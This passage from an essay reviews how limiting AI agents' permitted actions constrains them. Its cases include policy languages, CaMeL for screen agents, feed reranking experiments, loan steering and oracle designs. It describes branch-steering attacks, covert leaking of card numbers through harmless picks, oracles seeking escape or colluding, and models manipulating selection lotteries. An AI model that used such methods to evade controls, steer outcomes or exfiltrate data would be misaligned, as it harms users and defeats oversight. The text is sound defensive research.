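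Progent can prove that one policy is narrower than another, but not that the initial policy was good. When a language model writes the policy, the allowed calls are only predicted to be acceptable. Most of the failures on ASB involved harmful tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that people also make mistakes when writing policies by hand, and that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax a policy. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permitted actions, such as persuading an agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid choices.

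Progent's conditions refer to the arguments of a call, so in the refund example a rule can require that X be at most $80 and that Y be a certain card. It can't require that the lamp be back in the warehouse unless the refund tool checks this or the policy changes when the lamp arrives.

*AgentSpec* (2025) presents a language for writing rules with three parts: a triggering event, a condition, and a response. For example, when an agent is about to make a payment and the amount exceeds a limit, the system asks the user to confirm it. The paper includes versions for agents that run code, for robots and for self-driving cars. An agent with a limit of $500 per payment could still send $2,000 in five payments of $400. Preventing this requires a limit on the total, which ranked feeds also need when many small permitted choices add up.

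### What is hard to put on a list

Free text is the simplest example of an action that is hard to list in advance. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10²⁰⁰ possible sequences of 50 words. Rules can restrict an email's recipient and length or forbid links, but no simple rule can identify a misleading sentence.

In some applications, the model can select existing text instead of writing its own. For a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that the model only pick out relevant parts of the official leaflet, which the software then shows word for word, so the patient sees only approved text. A hostile prompt could still make the model leave out a warning, which can make the answer unacceptable even though every sentence in it is approved. The software could prevent this by always showing certain warnings, though this would make answers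 longer.

Code is harder to restrict, because "run this program" is one tool call that can do anything the computer permits. Tests can't prove that the code is correct, as the work on generated kernels showed. Asking for approval before dangerous commands also helps little if the agent can write the same commands into a file that a developer runs later. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for a programming agent, the agent sees third-party code only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with limits such as 30 characters for a name. The agent has to work without examples or explanations.

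The possible actions on a computer screen are easy to list, but the list is almost useless for restricting an agent to safe choices. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million places to click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same click can log in, delete data or open a malicious site, depending on what is on the screen, so a rule based only on coordinates can't distinguish these actions.

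In an adaptation of CaMeL for agents that use a screen, the planning model never sees the screen and has to write a program that covers whatever might appear. A second model looks at the screen and answers the program's queries. The programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. Of 109 automatically graded tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without this restriction, the restricted system completed 31 on the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. A user who can't tell which attempt succeeded would get less benefit than the second figure suggests.

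The fixed program stops a web page from adding new actions, but a deceptive page can still mislead the model that looks at the screen. If the program has a branch for closing pop-ups, the agent may click an advertisement made to look like a pop-up. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. They tried two ways of cross-checking that model's reports, and attacks defeated both.

Even a well-defined tool call can be acceptable in one situation and not in another. Deleting a file does little harm unless it is the only copy. Replying "yes, go ahead" is harmless or disastrous depending on the question. A checker that sees only the tool's name and arguments has to treat the harmless and harmful cases alike.

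### Actions that are safe only in isolation

Engineers can make a dangerous action acceptable by running it where it can't affect anything important. For example, they can let an agent run any code on an isolated computer with no network connection and no valuable data. The safety guarantee then depends on the isolation rather than on the agent's choices.

This protection disappears if the isolation fails. Suppose a company tests an agent's cybersecurity skills and tells it that it is in a simulation, where breaking into a system would harm nobody. If a configuration error connects the test environment to the internet, the agent may break into a real system, taking an action that is acceptable only in the simulation.

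A guarantee that holds whichever model makes the choices can't depend on the model noticing that the system is real and stopping, though a cautious model might do so. The software around the model has to confirm that the isolation is working before the first action, keep checking, and stop the run if a check fails. It should also withhold any action that the test doesn't need, so that a gap in the isolation does less damage.

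### Checking open-ended actions against a model of the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose a more general solution with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, or another certificate that people can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

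Applied to single actions, this gives the option set

A(s) = {a : under world model M, taking action a in state s satisfies φ with probability at least 1 − ε}.

A shield is a special case in which M is small enough for software to work out the safe actions in every state. The wider proposal would let an AI system suggest any action, including a long plan or a new program, but would accept it only with a valid certificate. Nobody would then need to understand the network that proposed the action.

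Suppose an agent proposes settings for an electricity grid. The world model could consist of equations for the flow of current, and the specification could require that no line exceed its safe load. The verifier would have to prove this for every level of demand in a given range. Engineers understand grids well enough to write much of this down. For the email to John Doe, the world model would have to predict what he will believe and do after reading it, and the specification would have to define what makes a message misleading.

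Critics doubt that the approach can extend far beyond cases like the grid. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that a proof applies to symbols, not the physical world. A strong guarantee against threats such as engineered diseases would require far more detailed models of biology and measurements of actual conditions than any that exist. A proof based on a poor model could also make people overconfident.

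Supporters can reply that a world model can be useful without being complete. It can be deliberately pessimistic, and it can include several competing theories, as in Fulton and Platzer's method, which allows only actions that are safe under every remaining model. This makes the guarantee more believable but leaves the agent fewer actions to choose from, and an agent that has to allow for every way a reader might react to an email may never be able to send one.

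Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has backed the idea with a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at its launch. Some of the necessary parts already work on a small scale. Language models can write proofs about planning heuristics and graphics kernels, and a small program can then check the proofs. This step is therefore becoming less of an obstacle than describing the world and deciding what to forbid. CaMeL and Progent avoid both problems by checking only where a value came from or whether a call matches a rule, without predicting the call's effects.

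## Ranked feeds and menus, where many permitted choices add up

A rule that checks an agent's payments one at a time can miss a total that is too large. The same problem arises on a larger scale in programs that order posts in a social-media feed or decide which offer each customer receives. Shields can handle sequences of actions that end in a physically unsafe state, but in a feed or menu every state may be fine, and the harm comes from how often the chooser picks each option and for whom.

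A rule that checks each option separately can't prevent harm that adds up across many choices. If the option set always contains a and b, a chooser can always pick a, always pick b, or pick a for some people and b for others. All these policies satisfy the rule. The guarantee φ has to hold for every such policy, so it can include only properties they all share.

### Reordering posts that a platform already permits

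A social-media platform decides which posts to allow, and a ranking algorithm then orders them for each user. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested how changes to the ranking affect people's feelings about the opposing political party in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent their feed to the researchers' server and could display it in a new order, so the researchers didn't need X's cooperation.

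A language model scored every political post by counting how many of eight attitudes it expressed, such as hostility towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classed posts expressing at least four as polarising. These made up about 11% of the average feed during the first three days, when the extension changed nothing.

For the next seven days, the extension altered the feeds of randomly chosen participants and left the others as controls. In an experiment with 727 people, it moved polarising posts far down the feed, where people would reach them only if they kept scrolling. In a parallel experiment with 529 people, it added polarising posts from other participants' feeds, which changed the content as well as the order.

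| Difference from the control group | Polarising posts moved down | Polarising posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to polarising posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The final version of the paper, published in *Science* in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, reports that warmth changed by two points in either direction. The researchers compare this to how much feelings between the parties have cooled in about three years. Reposts, likes and time spent on X did not change significantly, and 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience.

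"We didn't remove anything", one of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University's news site, but exposure to the demoted posts fell by 91%. People who stop scrolling don't see the posts further down the feed, so a ranking algorithm can come close to removing posts without any power to delete them.

The experiment covered only desktop browsers and people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of moving posts down runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points, so the true effect could be tiny. The final survey came a day after the experiment, by which time the effects on anger and sadness were no longer significant.

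*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test, which compared five new ranking methods with the platforms' own among 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. On average, the new methods narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by 1.5 points, but had no significant effect on support for partisan violence.

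Three of the five methods added or replaced posts, and the other two only changed the order. The first of these two moved constructive posts up and had no statistically significant effect on polarisation. The second also moved insults and outrage down, and it reduced polarisation by a small but significant 0.042 standard deviations. The difference between these two methods could be due to chance.

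Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found a different kind of effect from X's own algorithm. They randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions on policy and current events, but people who switched the other way did not move away from those positions. Feelings towards the parties did not change significantly.

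The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after it was turned off. So a ranking can change which posts are available for later rankings, and restoring the old order doesn't undo that. This algorithm also adds posts from accounts that users don't follow, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of order. Earlier experiments that turned off the algorithms on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects.

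### A lender with two lawful loans

Harm can also come from who receives which option. Suppose a lender has two lawful $10,000 loans. One costs $1,000 in interest, and the other costs $1,400 but lets the borrower skip a few payments. Both are suitable for every applicant, and a model trained to increase profit picks which one to offer each applicant.

The model learns that people in the south of the city rarely compare lenders. It offers the more expensive loan to 80% of southern applicants and to 20% of northern applicants with the same incomes and credit records. If 1,000 people from each area apply and all accept, the southern applicants pay $240,000 more in total. An inspector who checks any single offer will find a lawful loan that suits the applicant.

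The lender needs a rule on the distribution of choices. If p_S and p_N are the shares of southern and northern applicants who have received the dearer offer, the rule could be

|p_S − p_N| ≤ 0.05.

Software can enforce this by counting earlier choices and including the counts in the state s. If the shares have reached 55% and 50%, the option set for the next southern applicant contains only the cheaper loan. This turns the rule on the distribution into a rule on options that depends on earlier choices.

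This rule has awkward consequences. The software can't apply it without more data, because after one applicant from each area, both shares are either 0 or 100%. With the shares at 55% and 50%, the next northern applicant can receive only the more expensive loan, because a cheaper one would widen the gap. That applicant pays $400 more to balance the shares. The rule also protects only the groups it names, so the model could still steer older applicants to the more expensive loan.

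### Measuring the freedom that remains

Information theory can measure how much freedom a set of options leaves the chooser. A pick among k options carries at most log₂ k bits, and n picks carry at most n log₂ k. A hundred picks among 8 options can therefore carry 300 bits, which corresponds to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sequences. Thirty posts can be ordered in 30! ways, or about 108 bits, so ordering three such batches leaves more freedom than those hundred picks.

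A chooser could use this freedom to leak a secret. For example, a model with access to customers' payment details might repeatedly pick one of eight approved pictures for a public web page. Every picture is harmless, and so is each pick on its own, but 18 picks are enough to reveal a 16-digit card number to an outsider who knows the code. The number contains at most about 53 bits, and each pick can convey three.

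The number of bits is an upper limit on how much information the choices can convey, but it doesn't measure the harm they can do. Deciding whether to cut off a hospital's electricity takes one bit, while a sorting program may make millions of choices that affect only its speed.

### An oracle with a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose limiting this freedom in an oracle, an AI system that can act only by answering questions. They worry that a very capable oracle could write an answer that persuades people to give it more control. They consider the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, it wants to escape, and at least one possible answer would let it do so.

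In one proposal, a low-bandwidth oracle must pick its answer from a list that contains no dangerous answers. In the extreme case, it can say only yes or no. For more general questions, the proposal is to estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

The argument for this design is the usual one for option sets. The oracle's intelligence and motives don't matter if it has no means of giving a dangerous answer. It can still be useful. In one of their examples, L is a list of companies and the question is whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company turns out to rank r-th, the oracle's reward is

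R = (|L| − r) / (|L| − 1),

which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. Some answers are harder to grade, such as which research project to fund. There, people could fund the oracle's pick and another project drawn at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's pick did.

One objection is that an answer can make itself true. Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrate this with simulated companies whose profits depend partly on the forecast:

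profit = 0.7 × (profit with no forecast) + 0.6 × forecast.

Suppose a company would earn 6 if nobody saw a forecast of its profit. A forecast of 6 raises the profit to 7.8, so the forecast is off by 1.8. A forecast of 10 raises it to 10.2, so the forecast is off by only 0.2. An oracle that can choose any whole number and is rewarded for accuracy will therefore prefer 10 to 6, although every number looks harmless. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* raises the same concern about oracles judged on predictive accuracy. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that an oracle has more scope for self-fulfilling answers when it can phrase them freely. Limiting it to a short list of answers reduces that scope but doesn't eliminate it.

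Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the incentive. The system occasionally hides the oracle's answer from everyone and grades it automatically, and the oracle earns reward only for those answers. Its best forecast for the company is then 6. The design works only for questions that an automatic system can grade.

Answers can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose people are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so an answer takes 10 bits. They might ask two oracles for half of the answer each. Each half comes from the safe list, L, but the list of all pairs, L × L, may include a dangerous message. Armstrong and O'Rourke say the oracles could collude to produce it unless people can grade the first half before asking for the second.

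For the same reason, they require an oracle to care only about the reward for its current answer, but training may not produce such an oracle. Stuart Armstrong's *Contest* (2019) offered prizes for good questions to ask oracles. In the discussion under it, Evan Hubinger noted that the standard training method doesn't distinguish between a system that cares about reward in one episode and one that cares about reward across many. Paul Christiano objected more generally to inferring what a system will want from the rewards it receives, and preferred to ask which systems training would select.

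Wei Dai suggested that people write a list of possible actions, have an oracle pick the one with the best consequences, and reward it later according to judges' opinions. The commenter cousin_it replied that if one action would prevent a hostile AI from arising, the oracle might recommend a different one, because the hostile AI could then give the oracle the maximum reward. This scenario is speculative, but it shows why people who will act on an answer need to check more than its wording. Each action on the list has to be acceptable in the situation where the oracle might pick it.

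### When the chooser also supplies the options

A model has more influence if it also decides which options appear. If the lender's model lists suitable loans for an employee to choose from, it can leave out the cheaper one. A check that rejects bad loans on the list can't restore the missing one, and the employee has no other option to fall back on. In ComPilot, where a language model proposes loop transformations, the original program remains available, so a missing proposal only means a missed speedup.

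De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026), at the AI laboratory of the bank Santander, study this problem in *Towards Selection as Power*. They define selection power as the ability to influence outcomes by shaping the possible options, controlling which of them people see, and framing the reasons for and against each. A system can use this power to steer the result even when every option passes its individual checks.

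Their design leaves the model free to reason but takes most of the selection away from it:

- Separate software with no goals of its own generates more candidates than necessary. The model can't add or remove any.
- The model scores the candidates and writes arguments for and against each.
- Fixed rules remove candidates that break hard constraints, limit how widely the scores can spread, and drop any candidate that another beats on every measure. They also enforce variety and minimum scores.
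- A lottery weighted by the scores makes the final selection. The system commits to its random numbers before the model gives its scores and reveals them afterwards, so the model can't plan around them.
- A last check blocks any option that lacks required disclosures or arguments on both sides, and shuffles the order. Repeated faults stop the system until a person reviews it.

The researchers tested the design on 15 simulated tasks in fraud detection, payment monitoring and business reviews. The candidates were AI agents from a small fixed pool. To measure concentration, they used the index

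max over y of [P(y is selected) − 1/n],

where n is the number of options selected. It is zero if no candidate has an advantage. With every safeguard active, the average was 0.814, so the most favoured candidate typically had more than an 81% chance of selection. Removing or weakening single safeguards gave values between 0.786 and 0.822, which is hardly any change.

The researchers also simulated attempts by the model to manipulate the selection. With all safeguards active, 45% succeeded. Exaggerating the differences between scores worked best, succeeding in 83% of attempts across all configurations, while attempts to influence the order of presentation never worked. Removing the variety rule raised the overall success rate to 57%, more than removing any other single safeguard did.

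De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz conclude that the design prevents a model from forcing an outcome with certainty, but not from making it very likely. They also say the model has less power than it would in a conventional system, but their published results don't include one. They acknowledge that the pool was small, that most configurations had few runs, and that no real people made decisions. The tests show that such a system can run and keep records of what it does, but not that it spreads outcomes much more evenly.

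### Limiting the pattern

Generating the options outside the model has the clearest benefit of the remedies, because the model can't leave any out. Compilers and databases already list the legal choices for a model in this way. But the generator's designers can then leave options out. The remedy also doesn't change how the model chooses among the listed options, so it wouldn't help the southern borrowers if both loans were already on the list.

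A lottery among nearly equal options limits the chooser's control. Suppose the chooser has to name four of eight options and software picks one of the four with equal odds. The chooser controls at most 1 bit per pick instead of 3, or 100 bits over a hundred picks instead of 300, and no option can have more than a 25% chance on any pick. The Santander design used a weighted lottery, which has no such ceiling. The model's own scores shouldn't decide which options count as nearly equal, since it could score its favourite so far above the rest that no other option qualifies.

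Choosing at random lowers quality, because the fourth-best option may be much worse than the best. If the lender tossed a coin for every applicant, the steering would end, but the model would be pointless.

A platform can also limit the total by having its model make fewer choices. The model could pick one of eight published ranking rules each week for all users, which amounts to 156 bits a year, compared with 108 bits for ordering a single batch of 30 posts. People could examine all eight rules in advance, but the feed would lose most of its personalisation, and a bad pick would affect every user for a week.

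Audits of totals are used to find harmful patterns after the choices are made, without restricting the chooser beforehand. A gap of 80% against 20% would show up within a few dozen loan offers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between 55% and 50%, the lender would need about 1,600 applicants from each area. It would also have to record where applicants live and think to compare areas.

Counting the posts of each kind in a feed doesn't measure how they changed people's views. To measure that, the platform would need to keep a random group of users on a default ranking and survey both them and other users, as the field experiments did. Even a well-designed audit finds the pattern only after it has affected people, and Gauthier and colleagues' results suggest that turning the algorithm off may not reverse the effect.
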